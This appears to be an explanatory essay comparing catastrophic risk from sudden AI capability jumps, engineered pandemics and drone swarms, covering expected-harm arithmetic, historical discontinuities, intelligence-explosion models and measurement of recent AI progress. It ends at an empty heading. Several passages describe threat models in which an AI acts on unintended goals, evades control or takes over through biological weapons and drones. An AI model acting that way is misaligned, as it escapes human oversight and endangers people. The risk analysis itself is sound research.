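# Comparing three routes to catastrophe: sudden jumps in AI capability, engineered organisms and small weapons

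## The three routes to catastrophe and what must be fixed before comparing them

Research on catastrophic risk covers events such as pandemics, nuclear war and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which are far larger in scale than ordinary disasters. Money and skilled people for this work are scarce, so funders, governments and researchers have to decide which danger should get additional effort. Three candidates are a sudden jump in AI capability, an epidemic caused by an engineered organism, and mass killing with small, cheap weapons whose user nobody can identify. These dangers differ in kind, and a careless comparison can rank almost any of them first. A catastrophic outcome here means harm above a stated threshold, such as 100,000 or one million deaths.

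### The three routes

A capability jump is an advance in AI well above what past progress would have predicted. Its size is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, so a system that does this year what the trend had put a decade away is roughly a ten-year jump. A related idea, takeoff speed, is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, whether smoothly or in jumps. In the feared case, a company trains a new model under the safeguards that suited the previous one, and the model turns out far more capable than anyone had planned for. It then acts on goals its developer never intended, at a point when nobody can stop it. The people responsible may have meant no harm and only been in a hurry. A person in control of such a system could also deliberately use it to seize power.

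An engineered organism is a living thing or virus whose genetic material people have deliberately altered or designed. The feared case is an altered virus that spreads from person to person and reaches several continents before health authorities recognise it. Someone might release it on purpose. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts 15 countries that had biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, but suggests that the greater danger now comes from groups like ISIS or Aum Shinrikyo (the cult behind the 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway), or from disturbed individuals. The virus could also escape by accident, for example if a laboratory worker studying it to make a vaccine catches it and carries it home.

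Small weapons are small and cheap individually, and cause mass harm when used in large numbers. Today they are chiefly drones that work as autonomous weapons, meaning they select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Older writing also discusses hypothetical nanotechnology weapons. The feared case is that a very large number of armed drones attack a city and investigators cannot work out who sent them. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, well enough to act on it. Its absence is a large part of the worry, because an attacker who expects to stay unknown has less reason to fear retaliation. A state could carry out such an attack, and perhaps a well-funded armed group could too.

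### What sets the routes apart

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes these differences along seven dimensions. Intent separates misuse from accident. Competency separates an AI that succeeds at something people do not want from one that fails at something they do want. Entity records whether humans, AI or both cause the harm, and polarity whether it comes from one agent or the interaction of many. A linear risk runs step by step from cause to harm, while a non-linear one works through feedback and small failures that combine. Reach is "internalized" if the harm affects only those directly involved in the activity and "externalized" if it reaches third parties. Order separates direct effects from consequences of earlier effects.

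Chin rates deliberate attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as one class, and sudden loss of control over AI as another. Chin rates both as competent, single-agent, linear, internalized and first-order, but they differ in the other two dimensions, intent and entity. The attacks are intentional and carried out by humans, while loss of control has variable intent and AI as the entity. Chin does not rate small weapons separately, but mentions nanoweapons as similar to the chemical and biological class, and autonomous weapons as similar to cyberattacks, where the harm is intentional but the entity may be a human or an AI.

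Some of these ratings are hard to accept. An epidemic infects people who had no part in the activity that started it, so its harm is externalized by Chin's own definition. The same is true of an AI takeover that ends in human extinction. Laboratory accidents are missing, though they would clearly count as unintentional. Sudden loss of control is only one possible result of a capability jump. A jump might also make an epidemic more likely some years later, which looks like a second-order effect.

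Intent and entity are still worth keeping because they affect what anyone can do about a risk. Chin lists measures such as identity checks on customers and the disruption of malicious users for intentional harm, and accountability and the study of past failures for unintentional harm. Even intent can be hard to classify, though. Hendrycks and colleagues sort AI catastrophes by cause into intentional, structural, accidental and internal, and they discuss autonomous weapons under the structural heading because competition may push militaries into building them. Chin's comparison with cyberattacks treats the same weapons as misuse. Both can be true of one attack, since someone can choose to use drones that were built because of military rivalry.

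### A jump is a source of danger, an epidemic is a harm

Epidemics and drone attacks kill people directly, but a jump in AI capability does not itself kill anyone. Engineers still teach the account of risk in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which defines a hazard as a source of danger and says that risk includes the likelihood of that source causing actual loss. The ocean is a hazard, for example, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small in the *Queen Elizabeth*. In these terms, a capability jump is a hazard, while deaths from an epidemic or a drone attack are losses.

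The jump can also raise the other two risks. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and they list new biological weapons and drone swarms among the possible results. They expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to be significantly higher for many years, partly because human decisions and institutions would not speed up as the research did. But they add that the same progress could bring protection, such as better tracking of new pathogens. So a jump probably changes the risk of an epidemic, raising it if attackers make use of the jump first and lowering it if defenders do.

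Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* when they tried to make different AI companies' danger thresholds comparable. They chose expected harm as the unit for cyberattacks and biological attacks, but found too little evidence to give a number for biology. AI that automates AI research, a likely source of a sudden jump in capability, has no single pathway to harm. For this, instead of expected harm, they proposed measuring the rate of AI progress, establishing a baseline trend and checking whether a new model departs from it.

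That is reasonable for an alarm, but it means the jump isn't measured in the same terms as the other two routes. Comparing them requires two probabilities, one that the jump happens and one that a catastrophe follows. A forecaster who gives a jump a 20% chance within ten years, and then a 5% chance of a million deaths if it happens, has forecast a 1% chance of catastrophe by that route. The 1% is the figure to compare with someone's estimate for an epidemic. Using the 20% would be a mistake, and an easy one to make because the probability of the jump is more striking.

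### Expected harm and the threshold

Kaplan and Garrick describe a risk as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. The usual way to reduce such a list to one number is expected harm, which multiplies each scenario's probability by its consequence and adds up the results:

$$E = \sum_i p_i \, d_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of scenario $i$ and $d_i$ is the damage it would do. A 1% annual chance of an event that kills 500,000 people adds 5,000 expected deaths a year. For attacks, Anterola and colleagues replace the probability with the number of attempts a year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. This separates the effect of having more attackers from the effect of having more capable ones.

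Nobody has a record of past capability jumps of this kind to count, so these probabilities cannot be frequencies. Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as a degree of confidence and calibrate it against a lottery. Giving an event a 1% chance means being as confident that it will happen as that you will draw one particular coupon from a well-mixed basket of a hundred. On this view, probabilities are meant for situations where data are lacking, so a lack of data is no reason to avoid them.

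Expected harm has a weakness that Kaplan and Garrick were quick to point out. A rare enormous disaster and a frequent modest one can have the same product, and they are "clearly not the same thing at all". TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, makes the same complaint: the single figure does not reveal whether many small events or a few huge ones dominate the total. Engineers therefore also draw a curve that gives, for each number of deaths, the probability of reaching or exceeding it. Choosing a threshold amounts to reading that curve at one point, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Take two invented disasters:

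| Disaster | Annual probability | Deaths if it happens | Annual chance of over 100,000 deaths | Annual chance of over one million deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, smaller | 2% | 200,000 | 2% | 0% | 4,000 |
| Rare, larger | 0.2% | 5 million | 0.2% | 0.2% | 10,000 |

If the threshold for a catastrophe is 100,000 deaths, the smaller disaster ranks first because it is ten times as likely to cross it, but at one million deaths it no longer counts. The larger disaster has two and a half times as many expected deaths. These results are all correct, but they answer different questions. Someone planning hospital capacity has good reason to use the lower threshold, while someone worried about the survival of civilisation might want one well above both.

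Published definitions of catastrophe set very different thresholds. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on advanced AI, count a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Chin's definition requires several million deaths, a toll tens of thousands of times higher, or severe disruption to the global order. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which Chin calls one of the worst biological attacks in history, killed five people and infected 17 others, which is below both casualty thresholds.

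A threshold based on deaths also treats the routes unequally, because a capability jump that left people alive but permanently without control over their future would score zero. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used five severity levels across ten areas of harm to include such cases, and acknowledges that weighing deaths against damage to democracy involves many difficult judgments. Deaths are easier to count and compare, which is a decent reason to use them as long as readers keep in mind what this measure leaves out.

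### Period, baseline and condition

A probability without a period means very little. If an event has the same probability $p$ every year, and the years are independent of each other, the chance of at least one occurrence in $n$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The chance of getting through all $n$ years without the event is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one event is $1-(1-p)^n$. At 1% a year, that is about 9.6% over ten years, slightly less than the 10% from adding the yearly chances. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* applies the same reasoning to houses on a floodplain. A flood with a 1% chance in any year has a 26% chance of reaching such a house at least once during a 30-year mortgage.

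The formula assumes that $p$ stays the same, which is a weak assumption for a fast-moving technology. Suppose a risk starts at 0.5% a year and doubles annually, reaching 8% in the fifth year. Applying the formula to the first year's figure gives a five-year risk of 2.5%, but using each year's actual risk gives 14.7%. A forecast for one year may therefore be a poor guide to the decade around it, and anyone who converts an annual figure into a ten-year one is also forecasting the trend, intentionally or not.

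The baseline risk is the probability of an outcome without the change being studied. A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome if something else happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports both for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Its median expert put the annual risk at 0.3% as a baseline and 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. Quoting the 1.5% without that condition misstates the forecast. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that AI meets the condition, and takes 0.3% as the risk otherwise, should put the overall risk at 0.4 × 1.5% + 0.6 × 0.3%, or 0.78%. Once AI has clearly met the condition, the estimate becomes 1.5%.

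A figure can also cover every cause of a disaster or only the part that AI adds. Anterola and colleagues use the second kind, subtracting the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it and summing the differences over all pathways. In an example from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, certain AI capabilities raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The added part is 0.85 percentage points, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The total is the right basis for deciding how much to spend on preventing such attacks, and the added part for deciding how tightly to restrict the AI. Comparing the AI-added part of one route with the all-cause total of another makes the first look smaller than it is. This problem is greatest for laboratory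 accidents, because much of their risk has nothing to do with AI and would be left out if only the added part were counted.

### Counting the same deaths twice

The routes overlap because a jump in AI capability can raise the other two risks. An example with invented figures for a single decade shows the problem this causes. In this example, the chance of a capability jump is 10%, and the chance of an epidemic that kills more than a million people is 2% without a jump and 12% with one. The overall chance of such an epidemic is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3.0%, of which 1.2 percentage points follow a jump. There is also a 2.0% chance that a jump leads to some other catastrophe without an epidemic.

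An AI researcher who adds up the risk from everything that follows a jump gets 3.2%. A biosecurity researcher who adds up the risk from all epidemics gets 3.0%. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 6.2% when the total risk is 5.0%, because both include the epidemics that follow a jump. Kaplan and Garrick guard against this in a footnote, which says that the categories of scenario must be mutually exclusive, so that no event is in more than one.

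Following the footnote requires deciding which route the shared epidemics count towards, and in this example that decision determines the ranking. If they are counted by what directly kills people, epidemics rank first at 3.0% and the jump has 2.0%, but if they are counted by what set events in motion, the jump ranks first at 3.2% and epidemics have 1.8%. The first method suits someone who stockpiles protective equipment, which helps however the epidemic began, and the second suits someone who regulates AI developers. It is probably least confusing to count each death once, under its direct cause, and to state separately how much of each total depends on a jump. The same applies to small weapons. In the scenario Chin uses to illustrate sudden loss of control, the AI does its harm through biological weapons and drones, so a single imagined catastrophe could be included in the estimates for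 all three routes.

### Why the largest risk may not be the best one to work on

Tractability is how much a given effort would lower a risk. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls it solvability and defines it as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve. It is one of three factors in a widely used method. The others are scale (how much good it would do to solve the whole problem) and neglectedness (how far an extra person or dollar increases the resources already there). Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra person or dollar. Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013 and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

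80,000 Hours uses ageing to show that a problem can do well on some factors and badly on others. Ageing accounts in some way for almost two-thirds of global ill health, and few research institutes work on its underlying causes, so it does very well on scale and neglectedness. But many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about, which is a major reason against working on it now. The same factors apply to catastrophes. Suppose one risk has a 10% chance of occurring this decade, and doubling the effort against it would cut that chance by a hundredth, or 0.1 percentage points. Another has a 2% chance, and doubling the effort would cut it by a fifth, or 0.4 points. If current spending is $1 billion on the first and $100 million on the second, doubling the effort on the second gives four times the reduction for a tenth of the money, so each extra dollar spent there lowers the chance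 of catastrophe 40 times as much.

Greater tractability can make up for only a limited difference in the size of two risks. Thomas Kwa, in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that if each doubling of resources solves a similar fraction of a problem, then problems will not differ very much in tractability. Among problems that people spend time analysing, Kwa puts the spread at two to three orders of magnitude, whereas the 80,000 Hours scales allow eight for scale and six for neglectedness. In the invented case, the smaller risk was 20 times as tractable, which is well within that spread and enough to outweigh a fivefold difference in probability, but not a thousandfold one.

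How broadly a problem is defined also affects the comparison. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems, such as malaria, tend to rate higher than broad ones, such as global health, because whoever chose the narrow problem has already picked out a promising part of the broad one. "Accidents in laboratories that alter viruses" is a much narrower problem than "capability jumps in AI", so some of its apparent advantage in tractability would come from its narrower definition.

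## How often technologies jump, and whether AI should be different

The risk from a capability jump depends first on how likely a jump is. Historical records give some guidance, since they track progress in ships, bridges, explosives and much else over centuries. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to use those records in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last updated substantially in April 2020.

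### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers take a record of past progress, extend the trend to the date of a new result, and express the excess in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a score has been rising by 2 points a year and then rises by 12 points in one year. The trend predicted 2 of those points, and the other 10 would have taken five more years, so this is a five-year jump. In general, following AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the size of a jump in years is

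$$J = \frac{\Delta x}{v} - \Delta t$$

where $\Delta x$ is the gain since the last record, $v$ is the earlier yearly rate of progress and $\Delta t$ is the number of years since the last record. In the example, 12 points are six years of progress, and one year has passed, which leaves five. Because of the subtraction, a field that stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend all at once has a jump of zero. Where a trend grows by multiplication, the years come from the growth rate. If a measure normally doubles every year, an eightfold gain in one year is three years of progress and a two-year jump.

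The size of a jump depends heavily on which past trend the researcher extends. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warships of the time had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that trend.

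Estimates of a small jump can change between studies, as they did for chess programs. AI Impacts' early page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) gives the example of a 2007 jump in the best program's rating, equal to a bit over five years of progress. AI Impacts' later study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates the jump to 2008 and puts it at four years. Part of the jump seems to have occurred because testers moved some programs to faster computers at about the time a strong new program arrived. The study found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

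### The historical base rate

AI Impacts calls a jump large if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years. Of the 38 trends in its completed investigation, 20 had at least one moderate or large jump, and 15 had at least one large jump. Many of those trends were too patchy or irregular for a jump to be meaningful. Only ten events caused a large jump that clearly broke with an established trend, and they affected 12 of the 38 trends. The best-known example is nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power. The first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times its power.

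Grace puts the average rate of clear, large jumps at about 0.1% a year for each trend, or roughly 1% a decade. The researchers deliberately picked trends they suspected of jumping, so this figure is more like an upper bound than a typical rate. But at that rate, someone who watches 20 independent trends for a decade has an 18% chance of seeing at least one such jump. A jump on one of many AI tests is therefore much less surprising than a jump on a single test chosen in advance.

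The figure is also an awkward guide to AI because it measures jumps in years of progress. If a measure of AI doubles every six months, a ten-year jump is 20 doublings, or about a millionfold gain, and a 100-year jump is hard to imagine. A two-year jump would be a 16-fold gain, which might well be enough to make a company's safeguards inadequate, but the investigation did not count jumps that small. We can therefore infer rather little from the rarity of 100-year jumps about the AI jumps most likely to cause trouble.

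The 16 trends that followed a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the unclear ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. This is some reason to expect overall AI ability to move more smoothly than any one narrow skill. The investigation included only two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and neither had a jump of ten years.

Steady progress can also produce a jump when it crosses a threshold. Early aeroplanes got faster every year, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping, so ships kept the record for the crossing. The first aeroplane with enough range, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the quickest liner. Similarly, AI could improve steadily at every part of a job but be useless alone until it can do the last part. Grace points out that anyone who followed the speed of rockets could probably have foreseen the jump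 from long-range missiles in 1957, so a jump of this kind need not be a surprise.

Jumps also tend to coincide with changes in the rate of growth. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old trend.

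AI Impacts treats a move from zero to one separately. When a new brand makes its first scooter, the number of scooters of that brand goes from zero to one. The earlier rate of progress was zero, so dividing by it gives an infinite jump. This happens once for everything that starts from nothing, so counting these cases would make jumps seem both enormous and common. But setting them aside might miss an important jump, because the first AGI might start high on a measure that matters but that nobody had tracked before. AI Impacts replies that anything important enough would also show up in a broader and older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

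That reply is more convincing for useful abilities than for dangerous ones. Companies invest in whatever sells, which tends to smooth out progress in value for money. But an AI could become able to evade control without anyone trying to build that ability, and there may be no older measure of it. A dangerous jump can also happen without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to blow things up, but the jump in power per bomb still changed warfare.

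### One algorithm, one ape and many copies

AI Impacts reviewed the arguments that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies and found none of them convincing, though it called the question open. One argument is that intelligence may rest on a single simple algorithm, so whoever finds it will make most of the progress in one step. The reply is that people have invented many simple things before, and jumps have still been rare. If deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, is that algorithm, the step has already happened, and further progress will come mostly from adding computing power, which usually happens gradually. A quite different technique might still work far better. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress acknowledges that the model leaves out this possibility, and adds that such a technique could turn up at any time.

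Another argument for a sudden jump in AI compares humans with chimpanzees. The two are close relatives, yet only humans have been to the Moon, so a small change in the brain seems to have produced an enormous change in ability. AI Impacts answers that evolution selected for short-term survival and social success rather than technical skills such as rocketry, and it is not obvious that humans were far better at surviving and succeeding socially than their immediate ancestors. Developers who aim directly at human skills should therefore pass through a stage of slightly worse-than-human AI. Humans may also owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge, and less to individual brains.

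Davidson tried to rescue the ape argument with a thought experiment in which evolution selects only for speed, producing cheetahs and falcons, and then by a fluke produces humans, who build cars and rockets. Evolution would then have made a sudden leap in the trait it was selecting for. Davidson judged this kind of evidence two or three times as likely if a new technique can transform AI within a few months as if it can't, and called the resulting change of view relatively small. But someone who initially gave that possibility a 10% chance would raise it to between 18% and 25%, which is a fairly large change. The scenario is also imaginary, and would be only a single case if it had happened.

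The copying argument is that a finished AGI could quickly be copied a vast number of times. In Davidson's example, a developer spends four months training an AGI, then uses a tenth of the same computing power to run 100 million copies. AI Impacts replies that nearly all software can be copied quickly. A new audio player can spread to every computer in the world, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse and was already everywhere. Copying is therefore unlikely to create a jump, though it can enlarge one. A five-year jump with 100 million copies is much more dangerous than one confined to a single machine.

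### When AI improves AI

Most of the recent modelling concerns the argument that AI will speed up research on AI. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". AI Impacts found this argument unconvincing, because feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate events. It said it would change its mind if, among other things, quantitative models pointed to very fast growth. Economists have since built several quantitative models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues, against Good, that even fully automated research may not lead to an explosion, because improvements may get harder to find.

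The models' results depend on $r$, the returns to research. Doubling the research input multiplies software efficiency by $2^r$ (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*). Software efficiency is how much an AI program achieves with a given amount of computing. If AI does the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress therefore speeds up if $r$ is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency.

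In the simplest version, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and nothing else holds it back. Each doubling of the total research done so far then takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take:

| Returns to research ($r$) | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 18.2 months |
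| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* uses human population growth as an example of returns above 1. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, because more people meant more ideas for producing food. Population growth has since been slowing for decades.

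Estimates of $r$ for AI are uncomfortably close to 1. Another Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), put it between 1 and 4. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) put it at 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, in the simple version above, each doubling would take about 5% less time than the last. That meets the condition for an explosion, but progress would speed up only slightly in the first few years.

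Tadepalli argues that AI must both become more efficient and take over new research tasks fast enough. If AI gets cheaper to run but still cannot do some tasks, the human researchers doing those tasks will limit the pace. If AI can do more tasks but gets no cheaper to run, the same chips have to cover more work. Tadepalli estimates the returns on taking over tasks at 3.45, well above the required 1, but with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not a probability, since the simulations only sample the spread of published figures. The 49% also refers to faster progress, not to harm.

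Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, raised researchers' productivity by at least 15%. The best models had gained 16 points since February 2025, and engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below that threshold. The economists think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would make the true gain per point even lower. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising, and an average over more than a year would not show a recent increase.

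These two results conflict less than they seem to. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop has been while humans still did much of the research, and Tadepalli asked where the trends lead if they continue. It is quite possible the loop was too weak in 2026 and will be strong enough later.

### How limited computing power could break the loop

AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. Better software lets a company run more of these AI researchers on the same hardware, but if every promising idea needs a large experiment, the extra researchers will spend their time waiting for chips. Training a new model can also take months. Forethought concluded that these two obstacles would slow progress but might not stop it, partly because better algorithms have historically also made experiments and training runs more efficient.

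Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution. They examined how the mix of chips and staff at four AI companies changed between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing, for instance through more careful choice of experiments. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually caps progress unless new ideas become easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

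They got opposite answers depending on what they counted. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could easily replace computing power. But the largest models keep growing, and an experiment may have to be nearly as large as those models to be informative. When they counted how many experiments of that size a company could afford, the elasticity was about zero, so adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

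The data can't show which is right. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing. They acknowledge that if the ratio changed much over the decade, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Tadepalli's later model doesn't help, because it leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training. Its 49% therefore applies to a loop without this obstacle.

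A loop may also start and then stall. Suppose two processes each account for half of an AI system's running cost, and AI research can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes almost free, the total cost can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. A spurt could still pose a catastrophic risk, since it could be large enough to outrun a company's safeguards even if it ended soon afterwards.

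### Fast progress without a jump

Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. The post on Astral Codex Ten compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points next to it, but the slope is dangerously steep. Davidson's model has no jumps, but AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. AI far beyond human ability follows within another year. Some of the model's dates were soon outdated. For example, it put the point when investors recognize AI's importance around 2034, which the post, in 2023, already described as far too late.

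Gradual progress can bring powerful AI sooner. If moderately good AI already helps with research, the field reaches any given level of capability earlier than if humans did all the work up to some final breakthrough. A jump also may not lead to lasting progress. Egypt's Pyramid of Djoser was a large jump in the height of buildings, and Egyptians built ever taller pyramids for about a century afterwards. Then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

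How often people measure can decide whether they see a sudden jump or fast but continuous progress. If a feedback loop carried AI through ten years of earlier progress in one year, someone who tested it only at the end of that year would record a nine-year jump over the earlier trend, while someone who tested it every week would see many small steps, each a little bigger than the last. The difference matters because continuous progress, even when fast, gives some warning, provided that somebody is measuring and can act within weeks or months.

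### Sudden scores from smooth progress

AI researchers had a version of this argument in 2022 and 2023, over "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small language models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, which meant that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. To people worried about AI, this looked like evidence that dangerous abilities could appear without warning.

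Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attribute much of the effect to scoring. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and earns credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently, will get the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 70% a digit it succeeds about 3% of the time, and at 90% about 35%. Accuracy per digit rises by 20 points at each step, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden rise in arithmetic scores became largely smooth. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined appeared under just two harsh scoring rules.

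Later work found that scoring did not fully explain the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain level and then began to improve, even with scores that gave partial credit.

All-or-nothing scores are also sometimes the right ones. If an AI must get 20 steps right to complete a dangerous task, and it gets each step right 80% of the time, it will complete the task about 1% of the time. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete the task about 36% of the time. This rise in danger is real even if the AI improves smoothly at each step, but someone measuring the individual steps could have predicted it.

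## Checking current AI systems for a jump, and how one could lead to catastrophe

Deciding whether AI is jumping now is harder than finding jumps in old records, because most AI tests are useful only briefly. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores no longer show which is better, and the test's record ends. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, an April 2026 study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore used four measures that each cover a long run of models. The first was the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second was the time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. The third measure combined several mathematics tests, and the fourth came from WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside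 tools.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line and the fastest a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so they tested each curve on results they had not used to fit it. They fitted it to the earlier results, compared its predictions with the results from the next six months, then added another result and repeated the process. They also checked that more frequent releases were not making progress look faster than it was.

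Progress sped up on three of the four measures. The best predictor for these three was two straight lines, one for older language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so progress jumped and then stayed faster. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

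Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. This leaves risk assessments very uncertain, because a single switch to a steeper line and a curve that keeps getting steeper look similar over two years but lead to very different levels of capability after five.

Judging a jump from one new model is harder still. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The time horizon rose from about five hours to about 12, after previously doubling a little less than twice a year. If a doubling took seven months, the gain equalled almost nine months of earlier progress, a jump that put the new model about six months ahead of the trend. But the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the bottom of that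 range the model was slightly behind the trend, and at the top it was nearly two years ahead.

The interval is so wide because METR had few very long tasks, and the best models could already do most of the others. The problem remains, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

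### Steady progress across ordinary work

MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), also from April, discusses evidence from METR that AI can go from almost never to almost always succeeding at a task within a few years. If this happened across the economy, it could surprise workers. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found instead that AI's ability across work tasks rises steadily.

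The two April results are compatible. Epoch AI asked whether the trend had become steeper, and a steeper trend can still be smooth. An average over many tasks also hides sudden changes in individual tasks. Suppose AI takes one year to go from 10% to 90% success on each task, but the starting dates are spread evenly over a decade. Average success then rises by only about 8 percentage points a year.

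The choice of tasks probably matters too. Epoch AI found acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train a model on the result, but plenty of office work can't be checked this way. Progress in programming and mathematics is more useful for judging catastrophic risk than the average over all work, because the danger depends on a few abilities such as hacking and AI research, which both involve a lot of programming.

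Revenue is a check that doesn't depend on tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share increased, the total grew faster, even without either company speeding up.

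### What METR found inside Anthropic

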